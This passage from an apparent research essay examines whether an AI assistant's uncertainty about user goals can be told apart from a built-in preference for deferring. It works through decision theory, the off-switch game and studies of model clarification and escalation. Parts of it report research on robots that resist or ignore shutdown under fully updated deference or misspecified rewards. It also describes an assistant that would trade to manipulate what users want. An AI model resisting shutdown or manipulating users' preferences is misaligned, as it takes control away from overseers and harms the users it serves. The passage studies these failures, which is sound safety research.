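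Rescaling does neither, because multiplying all the utilities in a state by a positive number preserves their order and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, and the change in probability cancels the effect on bets. More fundamentally, no axiom of this kind can distinguish the two descriptions. Savage's axioms are conditions on preferences, and both descriptions imply the same preferences, so an axiom that holds under one must hold under the other.

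The probability in Savage's theorem is unique only if the utility function is the same in every state. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* calls this assumption "devoid of behavioral content", since no pattern of choices could show it to be false for an agent who satisfies the axioms. *The shape of incomplete preferences* says that scale factors that vary with the state would have "exactly the same effects as beliefs". The agent may still have definite beliefs. A person might be 99% sure of something, and know it, while making the choices of someone who is undecided.

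Preferences also fail to determine a single probability function in Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, for which Ethan Bolker supplied the main theorem (Steele and Stefánsson 2020, *Notes to Decision Theory*). The theory assigns both probability and desirability to propositions, including propositions about what the agent will do. The adjustment to a proposition's probability depends on its desirability, whereas rescaling allows a separate factor for each state. Suppose an agent faces two equally likely outcomes with desirabilities of 1 and −1. Probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, with desirabilities of 2/3 and −2, represent the same preferences.

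### When the unknown is a goal

The assumption that a prize has a constant value is reasonable for many everyday decisions. Someone who bets £10 on rain can ask themselves whether they would enjoy the money as much in wet weather as in dry, and they make both judgements with the same desires.

When the unknown is a goal, desires change from state to state. The cheap ticket does not have a constant value as a prize, because one kind of user prefers it to the fast ticket and the other prefers the fast one. Treating tickets as prizes therefore violates P3. Redescribing the outcomes as "the right ticket" and "the wrong ticket" gives all users the same ranking, but the right ticket is a different ticket for each, and giving it the same value under both goals assumes that success matters equally to both kinds of user.

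The users' preferences don't settle whether a right booking has the same value under both goals. One traveller may want to save £15 and another may need to reach a hospital before visiting hours end. Each traveller's choices, including choices between gambles, determine a utility function only up to its unit and zero point, and one traveller's preferences contain no information about the size of the other's unit. The booking table's value of 10 for a right booking under both goals was therefore a stipulation, and 5.05 and 500 would have described each traveller's preferences just as well.

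Money isn't a neutral measure either, because people with different goals may value it differently. Suppose both kinds of traveller would pay £20 to get the right ticket instead of the wrong one, but those who want the cheap ticket value an hour of their time at £10 and those who want the fast one value it at £50. The right ticket is then worth two hours to the first group and 24 minutes to the second. If an assistant with no hints is indifferent between the two bookings, an investigator will infer a prior of 0.5 on "cheap" by assuming that a pound matters equally under both goals, but 1/6 by assuming that an hour does.

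If the prior is instead held at 0.5, the unit affects which booking is better. The two tie when counted in pounds, but in hours the cheap ticket is five times as valuable as the fast one. In *The Effect of Exchange Rates on Statistical Decisions*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2011) criticise the usual practice of treating losses as pure numbers, because the units in which someone pays a loss can affect how decisions rank.

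The designer of an assistance game avoids the ambiguity by writing down the prior and the rewards for every θ on one scale. But someone who sees only the players' behaviour can't recover the rewards or the prior. If the designer doubled all the rewards under one goal and halved that goal's prior probability relative to the others, the same pairs of policies would be optimal. For the robot, this follows from the derivation above. For the human, it holds because the human already knows θ, and doubling every reward under that goal doesn't change which action is best.

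### Priors as weights on people

Social choice theory faces the same mathematical problem when it compares one person's gains with another's. When Demski lets each θ stand for a person, the prior becomes a set of weights on people. The result closely resembles a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that is often cited in defence of utilitarianism. Rubin had already compared an unknown state to a group of people. According to Wechsler, this comparison was one of the motives for the 1987 axioms, since nobody has a general way to compare different people's utility scales.

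Demski calls the connection between expected utility and social utility "an amusing mathematical pun" and warns that a shared derivation doesn't make them the same thing. This caution seems right for uncertainty about the weather. But uncertainty about goals is much closer to the social case, because each θ has its own utility function, as each person does.

Suppose an agent must choose one type of ticket for two travellers. One wants the cheap ticket, the other wants the fast one, and a compromise is worth 7 to each on the original scale. An agent that weights them equally chooses the compromise. It also chooses the compromise with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 if it multiplies the first traveller's utilities by 0.505 and the second's by 50. Without knowing the scales, nobody could tell from the 0.99 whether the agent was biased towards the first traveller. *Collective decisions under uncertainty*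 (2025) addresses this problem by comparing several situations and putting each person's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives the weights a definite ethical meaning. A prior inferred from an assistant's behaviour also needs a convention for scaling utilities before it can be interpreted as a belief.

The parallel between a prior over one user's goals and weights on different people has limits. There is a fact about what a single user wants, so we can ask whether a prior of 0.99 matches how often users want the cheap ticket. A weight on a person can be unfair, but it can't be inaccurate, because it isn't an estimate of anything. Fairness is also a reason to choose the compromise when two travellers must both live with the result, but that reason doesn't apply when there is only one traveller.

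The weights of people in a group can also change with evidence, as a prior does. Demski describes a result by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, about groups whose members have different beliefs as well as different utilities. If such a group adopts a policy that no alternative could improve on for everyone, each member's weight changes by Bayes' rule as observations come in. Suppose two members start with equal weights, and one thinks rain has a probability of 80% while the other thinks 20%. If it rains, the first member's weight becomes four times the second's. The members have in effect bet their influence on the weather, and neither has become more likely to be the "true" one. So an investigator who sees the weight that a network gives each goal change exactly as Bayes' rule requires cannot conclude from this that the weights were probabilities to begin with.

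## Can behaviour tell an uncertain assistant from a certain one that likes to defer?

Rescaling can make an undecided assistant look 99% sure of what the user wants, but never completely sure. Another rewriting removes the uncertainty by building it into the utility function. The safety argument for uncertain assistants assumes that they defer because they are uncertain, but an assistant that behaves the same way might defer because it values deferring.

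### When there is nothing more to learn

Suppose the booking assistant can't ask the user and gets no hints. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the user wants the cheap ticket, so booking the cheap ticket has an expected utility of 6 and booking the fast one has 4, and it books the cheap one. Another assistant is certain that this user would get 6 from the cheap ticket and 4 from the fast one, so it also books the cheap ticket.

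The same holds for long sequences of decisions. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that watches an expert, infers a probability distribution over the reward functions the expert might have, and then has to choose a policy of its own. A reward function R gives each state of the world a number. The value of a policy π is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights w(π) that depend on how often and how soon the agent can expect to reach each state. Averaging over the possible reward functions gives

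E[w(π) · R] = w(π) · E[R]

The best policy under uncertainty is therefore the best policy for the average reward function. An agent certain that this average was the true reward function would behave the same way.

This derivation requires the weights to be the same whatever the true reward function is, which holds only if the agent can't learn more about that function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this assumption fails once a human can react to what the agent does. In the booking example with a prior of 0.5, each ticket is worth 5 on average. An assistant certain of those two values would never ask, because either ticket would still be worth 5 after the answer, and asking would subtract 3. The uncertain assistant asks because it expects to end up with 7.

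Asking rules out an assistant whose fixed utility depends only on the ticket and the penalty for asking. The assistant could still have a fixed utility that depends on something else, so asking doesn't show that it is uncertain.

### A fixed utility over histories

A *history* is the full record of what an assistant has observed and done, including the user's replies. We can give each history h a single number by averaging over the goals that remain possible at the end of it:

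U(h) = Σ P(θ | h) · u(h, θ)

The goal θ doesn't appear on the left-hand side. For the booking assistant with a prior of 0.5, the formula gives these values:

| History | Utility |
|---|---|
| Book either ticket without asking | 5 |
| Ask, hear "cheap", book the cheap ticket | 7 |
| Ask, hear "cheap", book the fast ticket | −3 |
| Ask, hear "fast", book the fast ticket | 7 |
| Ask, hear "fast", book the cheap ticket | −3 |

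A second assistant could have this table as its utility function. It has no prior over what the user wants. It gets more utility from a booking that matches the user's reply, and it assigns each reply a probability of one half. Asking has an expected utility of 7 and booking at once has an expected utility of 5, so it asks and then books whatever the user says.

The two assistants agree about every other policy too. The first one's expected utility for a policy is an average over goals and histories, and the order of averaging makes no difference:

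Σ P(θ) · P(h | θ, π) · u(h, θ) = Σ P(h | π) · U(h)

The sum on the left is over goals and histories, and the sum on the right is over histories alone. The second assistant still needs probabilities for what the user will say, but not for what is good for the user.

Game theorists use a similar method, the Harsanyi transformation, when players don't know one another's preferences. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) applies it to a robot that doesn't know how much a human would value an action. "Nature" draws the unknown utility at the start of the game, with probabilities that both players know. The robot then knows the rules completely and is uncertain only about the outcome of a chance event. Averaging the utility over the possible outcomes within each history gives U(h).

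This utility is less artificial than the trivial one that makes any policy optimal. It describes an assistant that wants to do as it is told. Limiting utility to the ticket and the time spent, as before, would exclude it, but would also exclude every other assistant whose basic aim is to follow instructions. That aim is plausible for a system trained to follow instructions.

### The off-switch game

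In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game, a robot is considering an action with utility u for a human. Only the human knows u. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Switching the robot off has utility 0, so a rational human lets it go ahead only if u is positive.

Acting is therefore worth E[u] to the robot, switching off is worth 0, and deferring is worth E[max(u, 0)]. If u is +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3, the values are:

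- Act: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4
- Switch off: 0
- Defer: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Deferring can't be worse than the alternatives, because max(u, 0) is never less than u or 0. It is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of u. The advantage of deferring over acting is the expected loss that the human prevents, which here is 0.3 × 10 = 3.

A second robot has no uncertainty. It assigns a value of 7 to waiting, 4 to acting and 0 to being off, regardless of why the human might switch it off. It waits too, and nothing in a single round of this game distinguishes it from the first robot.

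*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is only boundedly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utilities. So if we already know that a robot cares only about the human's utility, and we see it wait for a fallible human, we can conclude that it is uncertain. The theorem doesn't cover the second robot, which also cares about waiting.

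*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi) proposes such a robot, with five separate utilities, all defined on histories. The first gives the agent +1 for waiting for the human and −1 for acting directly or switching itself off. The others reward preserving the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The first utility is weighted heavily enough that no gain in the others can make up for not waiting. Nayebi proves that every optimal policy in the one-round game waits whenever waiting is available. The agent may have beliefs about whether the action is good, but they don't affect whether it waits.

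### When an uncertain robot should stop deferring

More varied situations can separate the two robots, such as ones where the human is less reliable. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whichever sign u has. Deferring is then worth 7 − 10e to the uncertain robot, so it prefers to act once e exceeds 0.3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Nayebi's agent would still defer, because its guarantee holds however irrational the human is.

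We can also vary the amount of evidence the robot has. Suppose deferring reduces the payoff by 0.5 because the human has to stop and look at the plan. At a probability of 0.7 that the action is good, deferring is still better, by 6.5 to 4. At 0.99, acting is worth 9.9 − 0.1 = 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 0.5 = 9.4, so the robot should act without waiting. It should switch at 0.95, where the expected loss that the human would prevent has fallen to 0.5, whereas a robot that values waiting for its own sake has no such threshold.

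The test works only if deferring carries a penalty. Without one, the uncertain robot would prefer to defer at any probability below 1 and would be indifferent at exactly 1.

AI safety researchers know this pattern as the problem of *fully updated deference*. They worry that a robot will defer only until it has learned all it can about what people want, and will then pursue its best estimate whether or not anyone objects. If it can foresee this, it may resist being switched off even earlier, so that it can finish learning. Others reply that a robot with a sound prior and a sound model of human behaviour would by then be right about what people want, so the real danger is an error in one of those. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, presents cases of this kind, in which programmers' errors in the set of possible reward functions remove the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown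 command. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.)

An assistant may defer less as its evidence about the user improves. This is a problem for safety, but looking for it is useful for diagnosis, because a simple preference for deferring can't explain the change.

The opposite inference, from disobedience to certainty, is weaker because an uncertain robot may also disobey. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* extends the off-switch game to 100 rounds and gives the robot two possible actions. The robot proposes the first, and the human tells it to shut off. It now knows that the first action is bad, but it is still unsure about the second, which might prove valuable over the remaining 99 rounds. The optimal robot therefore stays on, does nothing for the rest of the round, and proposes the second action in the next one. If the human can also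 say "wait", the robot obeys the instruction to shut off, because that instruction then implies that no other action is worth proposing.

A robot's response to correction also depends on how it interprets people. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game, one human move is the only sensible move for the first shape and one of two equally sensible moves for the second. The robot described earlier, which assumes the human is working alone, therefore treats the move as twice as likely under the first shape. If its prior on that shape is b, its posterior is 2b/(1 + b), which exceeds one half only if b is above one third, meaning that its prior on the other shape must be below two thirds.

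The paper's alternative robot assumes that the human chose the move in order to be understood. A human who anticipates the robot's response will use a different move for each shape, so if the human is perfectly rational, one move identifies the correct shape. This robot will change course even if its prior on that shape was 0.01. An investigator who saw this and thought the robot was interpreting moves in the first way would conclude that its prior was above one third.

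### A fixed utility that also stops waiting

Can a robot without uncertainty about goals imitate the switch from deferring to acting? It can if its utility depends on the evidence in the history. Suppose the uncertain robot sometimes receives a favourable sign, which is three times as likely if the action is good. Starting from 0.7, and with deferring still costing 0.5, its values change as follows:

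| Favourable signs so far | Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 4.00 | 6.50 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 7.50 | 8.25 |
| 2 | 0.955 | 9.09 | 9.05 |
| 3 | 0.984 | 9.69 | 9.34 |

The uncertain robot starts to act after the second sign. Another robot could start at the same moment with the last two columns as its utilities and no second column. It would value acting more after each sign, without taking the sign as evidence of anything. The formula for U(h) guarantees that such a utility exists for any pattern of evidence we might try, so no experiment on behaviour alone can exclude every robot of this kind.

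The experiment still excludes the simple ones. A robot that values waiting at 7 and acting at 4 whatever happens will be caught out by the third row of the table. A robot that has merely learned to stop waiting after two signs will pass, but we can then change the stakes. The uncertain robot acts when the probability that the action is good exceeds

1 − (cost of deferring) / (loss if the action is bad)

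Doubling the possible loss from 10 to 20 raises the threshold from 0.95 to 0.975, so the robot should wait for a third sign, while a robot following the fixed rule would still act after two.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows the practical side of this difference in a comparison using language models. Its assistant decides whether to ask by the same kind of explicit calculation as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant. In one task, it recommends one of three flights to a user whose choices it has seen in five earlier rounds. Its competitors include a rule that asks until the model's stated confidence passes a threshold. That threshold needs tuning by hand for each task and each penalty for asking, whereas the explicit calculation adjusts without tuning. The assistant using the calculation did at least as well as the best hand-tuned competitor in 18 of 20 conditions.

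A utility over histories can also match these adjustments, but it needs a separate entry for every combination of evidence, stakes and cost. A description based on uncertainty needs only a prior, the strength of each piece of evidence and a few payoffs, and it predicts behaviour in combinations nobody has tried. That is a good reason for an investigator to use it, though only as an as-if description.

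### Do people and language models ask more when they are unsure?

People are a useful comparison because we have independent reasons to think they have beliefs about what others want. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) modelled people's decisions to ask using *expected regret*, which is how much worse, on average, the best available action is than the best action under full information. For the booking assistant, expected regret is 5 at a probability of 0.5 and 1 at a probability of 0.9. It rises with uncertainty and with the stakes, and uncertainty matters most when the stakes are high.

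In the first experiment, 125 participants responded to questions such as "What drinks do you have?" With eight drinks on offer, they more often asked what the customer wanted when alcoholic and soft drinks were equally likely to be the preference than when one type was almost certain. With four drinks, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked, because they could list every drink.

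In the second, 120 participants rated how likely they would be to ask before carrying out a request, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings were about 20 points higher when a request had two possible meanings instead of one. A third possible meaning didn't raise them further, though it increases the chance of guessing wrong from a half to two thirds. Ratings were about 4.5 points higher when a mistake would be more serious. So even people match the ideal only roughly, and an investigator shouldn't rule out uncertainty in a network just because its questions don't follow the formula exactly.

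Language models rarely ask for clarification, even on questions they can identify as ambiguous. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as one about a president that doesn't mention a year. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly said yes for 60–80% of the ambiguous ones, although they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When given the questions to answer, the models typically answered more than 95% of them, and the model that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. The study tested older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

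This gap has at least two explanations. The models may be uncertain about what the user means but treat asking as highly undesirable, or a wrong guess as a minor problem. Or a model's judgement of whether a question is ambiguous may be unconnected to how it chooses its reply. The low rate of asking is consistent with both explanations. Telling models to ask doesn't reliably close the gap. Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, told three vision-language models to request clarification when uncertain, and the models often failed to do so appropriately even in simple tasks.

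*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compares models' questions with their reported beliefs more directly. In its task, a person describes a puzzle piece and a model has to pick it out from 24 candidates. The researchers replayed recorded games to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and separately asked each model for its probability that each piece was the right one. When the researchers showed the pieces as images, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5 on 16.7% and GPT-5.5 on 6.2%. The models' reported probabilities were more spread out on turns where they asked than on turns where they placed a piece, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.39, which is evidence against a fixed tendency to ask.

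When the researchers made the descriptions vaguer, the models reported more uncertainty and placed fewer pieces. When they instead added pieces that looked like the right one, however, accuracy fell by 12 to 25 points at each step, but reported uncertainty hardly rose and the models were no more reluctant to place a piece. They often moved their confidence to one of the look-alikes instead of dividing it among them. An assistant with accurate beliefs would have hesitated in both cases. The results fit an assistant that acts on its uncertainty but is bad at noticing rival candidates. They also fit one that has learned to ask when the wording is vague, which requires no probabilities over what the user means.

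*Act or Escalate?* (2026), a study of when models hand decisions back to people, is the closest experimental counterpart to the two robots. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight models to predict recorded human decisions and outcomes, such as which of two films a user had rated more highly or whether a guest had cancelled a hotel booking. They told each model how accurate a simple statistical rule was in cases of that kind, then asked it to choose between going ahead with its prediction and escalating to a human. Only some of the tasks concern what a person wants, but the choice has the same structure as the off-switch game with a penalty for deferring.

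Every model escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, so none had a fixed tendency to defer. But the accuracy at which a model would escalate half the time varied widely, from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A figure over 100% means that the fitted line stayed above a 50% escalation rate even at perfect accuracy. The models had no information about the costs of errors or escalation in this version, so none of these thresholds was a mistake.

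DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also estimated each model's belief about its own accuracy. The estimates were 76% for Llama 3.3 70B and 80% for GPT-5-mini, a small difference for two models with such different thresholds. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest estimate, 97%, and still preferred to escalate, so it looks very much like a confident assistant that likes to defer.

That description assumes, though, that the model's attitude to escalation is the same with and without a stated accuracy. To get each estimate, the researchers removed the stated accuracy, measured how often the model escalated, and found the stated accuracy that had produced the same rate. If Mixtral escalates more readily whenever a prompt mentions error rates, its 97% reflects that habit rather than confidence.

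Training can also change deference directly. When the researchers told Qwen3.5-9B that an error was four times as bad as an escalation, it made the choice with the lower expected loss 64% of the time, barely better than the 62% it managed without being told. They then trained it on worked examples of calculating the expected loss from the stated accuracy. Afterwards it chose correctly in every test on film preferences, which the training had left out. It had therefore learned how to turn a stated probability into a decision, not anything new about what film-watchers like. When the researchers removed the stated accuracy, the model made up a figure and used it in the calculation, and its score fell to about 84%.

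## What further assumptions would single out one prior?

The unsure and confident booking assistants behave identically because each gives the two goals equal *weight*, which is probability multiplied by stakes. An investigator can single out one prior only by assuming something about the stakes or by finding choices that probability and stakes affect differently.

### Putting every goal on one scale

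The most direct assumption is a convention that the worst outcome under every goal has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. If an investigator starts from a description with prior p, the convention leads to the prior

q(θ) ∝ p(θ) · (best utility under θ − worst utility under θ)

where ∝ means that we scale the results to sum to one. The unsure assistant's utilities run from 0 to 10 under both goals, so its prior stays at 0.5. The confident assistant's run from 0 to 5.05 and from 0 to 500. Since 0.99 × 5.05 and 0.01 × 500 both equal 5, its prior becomes 0.5 too. The convention therefore gives one answer for all the descriptions that fit the same behaviour.

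The answer depends on which outcomes we list. Suppose we add "miss the trip", worth −10 to users who want the cheap ticket and −90 to those who want the fast one. The ranges are now 20 and 100, so the prior on "cheap" is (0.5 × 20) / (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 100) = 1/6.

| | User wants cheap | User wants fast |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| Right ticket without asking | 1 | 1 |
| Right ticket after asking | 0.85 | 0.97 |
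| Wrong ticket | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Miss the trip | 0 | 0 |

Both bookings now have an expected utility of about 0.917 and asking has 0.95, so the assistant still asks. It would never choose to miss the trip, because even the wrong ticket is better under both goals, yet adding that outcome lowered the prior from 1/2 to 1/6. An investigator can't learn how bad missing the trip is from ordinary bookings, and would have to offer gambles that risk it, such as a ticket with a tight connection.

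Anchoring the scale to the right and wrong tickets would restore 0.5, whatever else is on the list. But this just assumes that the right ticket matters equally to both kinds of user. In *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2025) similarly criticises economists who assume that utility is the same in every state, calling this an "arbitrary model selection".

Tsakas imagines a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, her probability that he will recover is 0.9. If a dollar is worth nine times as much to her when he is well, it is 0.5. Either probability, paired with its assumption about the value of a dollar, correctly predicts which insurance she will buy, but the two may lead to different predictions about whether she will book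 a holiday for next summer. Asking whether an assistant is too sure of what its users want is like asking about the holiday, so an auditor can't choose a utility scale just because it is convenient.

### Choices that change what people want

In 1961 the economist Jacques Drèze proposed studying agents who can influence which state of the world occurs. Suppose the booking assistant can show people an advertisement for discount fares before they decide what they want, and that the advertisement raises the probability of "cheap" from 0.5 to 0.8.

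Turning the prior of 0.5 into 0.99 means multiplying the probability of "cheap" by 1.98 and that of "fast" by 0.02, and dividing the utilities by the same factors. If the utilities are the same with or without the advertisement, these factors must also apply to 0.8 and 0.2. They give 1.584 and 0.004, which sum to 1.588, so they can't be probabilities. For any factors x and y to work in both cases, they would have to satisfy

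0.5x + 0.5y = 1
0.8x + 0.2y = 1

The only solution is x = y = 1, which leaves the prior where it was.

With more goals, the assistant needs more kinds of influence. Baccelli proves a uniqueness result for agents who have as many *linearly independent* probability distributions as there are states, meaning that none of the distributions is a weighted sum of the others. In one example from Baccelli, an agent can choose between (1/6, 1/3, 1/2), (1/8, 1/2, 3/8) and (1/12, 2/3, 1/4). The third state is three times as likely as the first in every distribution, so the agent's choices can't separate the probabilities of those two states from their stakes. The choices fit equally well if the two states are equally likely under each distribution and their stakes are rescaled to compensate.

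The result also requires a best and a worst option and finitely many distributions, each giving every state some probability. Exerting influence must either leave the agent's utility unchanged or reduce it by the same amount however the agent uses that influence. Finally, the utility of an outcome may depend on the state but not also on the chosen action. *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli, 2021) explains that if probabilities and utilities both vary with the action, their changes can offset each other. For example, an assistant might be 80% sure that the user wants the cheap ticket whenever it considers booking one, but value success at only 6.25. It would rate that booking exactly as the unsure assistant does, with its 50% confidence and value of 10, because 0.8 × 6.25 = 0.5 × 10.

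These conditions are not quite enough. Mononen's *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* gives a counterexample in which an agent weights two states equally unless both payoffs are zero, in which case it puts all the weight on the first state. The two distributions are linearly independent, but the second never makes a difference, because any average of zeros is zero. Baccelli's theorem excludes probabilities of zero, but weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would cause the same problem. The influence must therefore affect some choice that we can observe.

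For human goals, this means observing what a system would give up to change what people want. The unsure and confident assistants would then behave differently. If the unsure one could make all its users want the same ticket, it would get 10 whichever ticket that was. The confident one would get 5.05 if they all wanted the cheap ticket and 500 if they all wanted the fast one, so it would give up a lot to make people care about speed.

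Few developers would want to deploy an assistant that makes such trades. An assistant that refuses to manipulate users, whatever the reward, also violates the condition on costs, because it treats influence itself as bad. In the standard assistance game, the assistant can't influence θ, which is fixed before play begins. Tsakas points out that the method doesn't apply to facts that are already settled, and a user who has typed a request usually has a goal already. A milder experiment would let the assistant choose which of two groups to serve, one with more price-conscious users than the other. The algebra is the same and nobody's wishes change, although the assistant might prefer one group for reasons of fairness.

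### Systems that don't maximise expected utility

Economists long believed that only influence of this kind could reveal beliefs through choices. Baccelli argues that some agents reveal their beliefs without it, because they don't maximise expected utility. Suppose an assistant considers every prior from 0.3 to 0.7 on "cheap" and rates each option by its lowest expected utility across that range. It evaluates an option that pays more under "cheap" with a prior of 0.3, and one that pays more under "fast" with a prior of 0.7. A rescaling would have to keep both distributions summing to one:

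0.3x + 0.7y = 1
0.7x + 0.3y = 1

Again only x = y = 1 works.

Mononen gives the example of an extremely cautious person who considers every probability of injury from 0 to 1 and buys enough health insurance to be equally well off injured or healthy. An observer can infer from the purchase which amounts of money have equal utility in the two states, and this provides the missing common scale.

Mononen proves that, for a large family of such models, choices identify the agent's set of probabilities if its uncertainty is *full-dimensional*, which roughly means that the agent is unsure about the relative likelihood of every pair of states. Identification fails wherever all the agent's priors agree. The extreme case is an agent with a single prior, as in expected utility, and Mononen calls the failure of identification there a "knife-edge case".

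The method returns a range of priors, so it does little to show which single prior an assistant has. Baccelli also warns that such a range may mix beliefs with attitudes to uncertainty. An assistant that acts on priors from 0.3 to 0.7 may have little information about its users, or it may have a lot and be cautious. *A Non-Bayesian Theory of State-Dependent Utility* (Hill 2019) offers a model that separates beliefs from tastes, but according to Mononen, Hill assumes that the best and worst options each have the same utility in every state, which is again an assumption about a common scale.

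### Hypothetical choices and direct questions

An investigator could instead specify a probability for each state and find out what the assistant would choose if it held those probabilities. If its tastes stay the same, comparing these choices with its actual ones gives its actual probabilities. Karni, Schmeidler and Vind worked out this approach in 1983 for outcomes that are lotteries, and Wakker (1987), in *Subjective Probabilities for State Dependent Continuous Utility*, extended it to outcomes such as amounts of money.

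Suppose we tell both booking assistants to assume that half of all users want each ticket. The unsure one keeps asking. The confident one values booking the cheap ticket at about 2.5, asking at about 177 and booking the fast ticket at 250, so it books the fast ticket immediately. Under these even odds, it gives "fast" 99 times the weight of "cheap". Without that instruction it gives them equal weight, so its own odds on "cheap" must be 99 to 1.

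Wakker shows that when outcomes are amounts of money, the agent's preferences must have the same strength in the hypothetical case, as well as the same order. Otherwise the agent could keep its ranking but exaggerate the difference between a good outcome and a very good one, and there would be no fixed ratio of weights to compare.

Tsakas considers hypothetical choices cumbersome to collect from people, but language models readily accept suppositions in a prompt. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiment came close to this method by telling models how accurate a prediction rule was. Consistency is harder to ensure, because a prompt that mentions how many users want speed might also make speed seem more important to the model.

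The investigator could also ask the assistant for its probabilities. Baccelli quotes the decision theorist Robert Nau's view that true probabilities make sense only as primitives, "revealed by unsubstantiated verbal reports". The investigator would need to test separately whether the assistant's stated probabilities match its choices.

Rewarding accurate answers doesn't remove the problem of scale. The usual method, the *quadratic scoring rule*, subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the error. Tsakas shows that a risk-neutral agent facing this rule reports the odds

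reported odds = actual odds × (value of a dollar in the first state / value of a dollar in the second)

If the confident assistant values the reward 99 times as much when the user wants the fast ticket, its odds of 99 to 1 become 1 to 1, so it reports a probability of 0.5.

Tsakas proposes asking about something else, called a *proxy*. Suppose the paralysed man has a 50% chance of receiving a new drug in a trial and otherwise gets a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which he received. The investigator can therefore use bets to learn her probability that he got the drug if he recovers, and her probability that he got it if he doesn't. Each bet pays out in only one of those cases, so it doesn't matter that money is worth more to her in one case than in the other.

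Suppose her answers are 0.8 and 0.4. Her probability r that he recovers must then satisfy

0.8r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.5

which gives r = 0.25. This includes the drug's possible benefit. The probability that he recovers and received the placebo is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, and dividing by the 0.5 chance of a placebo gives 0.10, her probability that he would recover without the trial.

For the booking assistant, the proxy could be whether the user has a business account. If half of all users have one, and the assistant's bets imply that the probability of having one is 0.2 for users who want the cheap ticket and 0.7 for those who want the fast one, then its prior on "cheap" is 0.4, however unequal the stakes are.

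The method requires that the assistant have no stake in the account type given the goal, and that it assign a probability of 0.5 to business accounts. Tsakas accepts that choices can't confirm either assumption. The second matters here because if the assistant actually assigns 0.6, the same bets imply a prior of 0.2 instead of 0.4.

Tsakas also describes a related method by Lu, which uses the frequencies of many choices made after independent signals. This is impractical for a single medical case, but investigators can run a network as often as they like.

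### Preferring the simplest explanation

When several theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that this doesn't work for explanations of human behaviour.

An explanation of a person's behaviour has two parts here, a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation. The *planner* p turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) explains a policy π if p(R) = π. The observer already knows π completely, so more data can't help them choose between pairs that explain it.

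Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that any reward function can explain any policy. Their one-line proof pairs the reward function with a planner that ignores it and always produces that policy. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function, and acting on the wrong one could have very bad results. Using a result by Everitt and colleagues, they show that for any policy an AI system might follow, there is a possible reward function under which the policy's shortfall is at least half the worst possible.

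They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Three "degenerate" pairs fit every policy:

- a planner that always produces π, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else;
- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negatives of those rewards.

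The degenerate pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits the policy π. Applying a fitting pair's planner to its reward function produces π and takes only a short extra instruction, so the shortest program for π is at most slightly longer than the shortest program for the simplest fitting pair. Each degenerate pair needs only a program for π and a few more lines, so its length is within a small constant of the minimum.

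Reversing the signs of both parts also leaves the policy unchanged. Every explanation therefore has a counterpart of almost the same length in which the person wants the opposite and is systematically bad at getting it.

These results depend on the programming language, because a contrived one could give the correct pair a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum are short. They also extend the results to measures of simplicity that count running time.

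Their remaining claim, that the explanation people would endorse is more complex than the degenerate ones, is a conjecture. That explanation would have to specify the strength of every bias and explain why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and nobody has found a simple procedure for deciding.

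Critics reply that these points show only that the endorsed explanation is complex. Human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest program that produces it might combine the right goals with the right biases. This is a fair objection to the conjecture, but that program's twin with reversed signs would still be almost as short.

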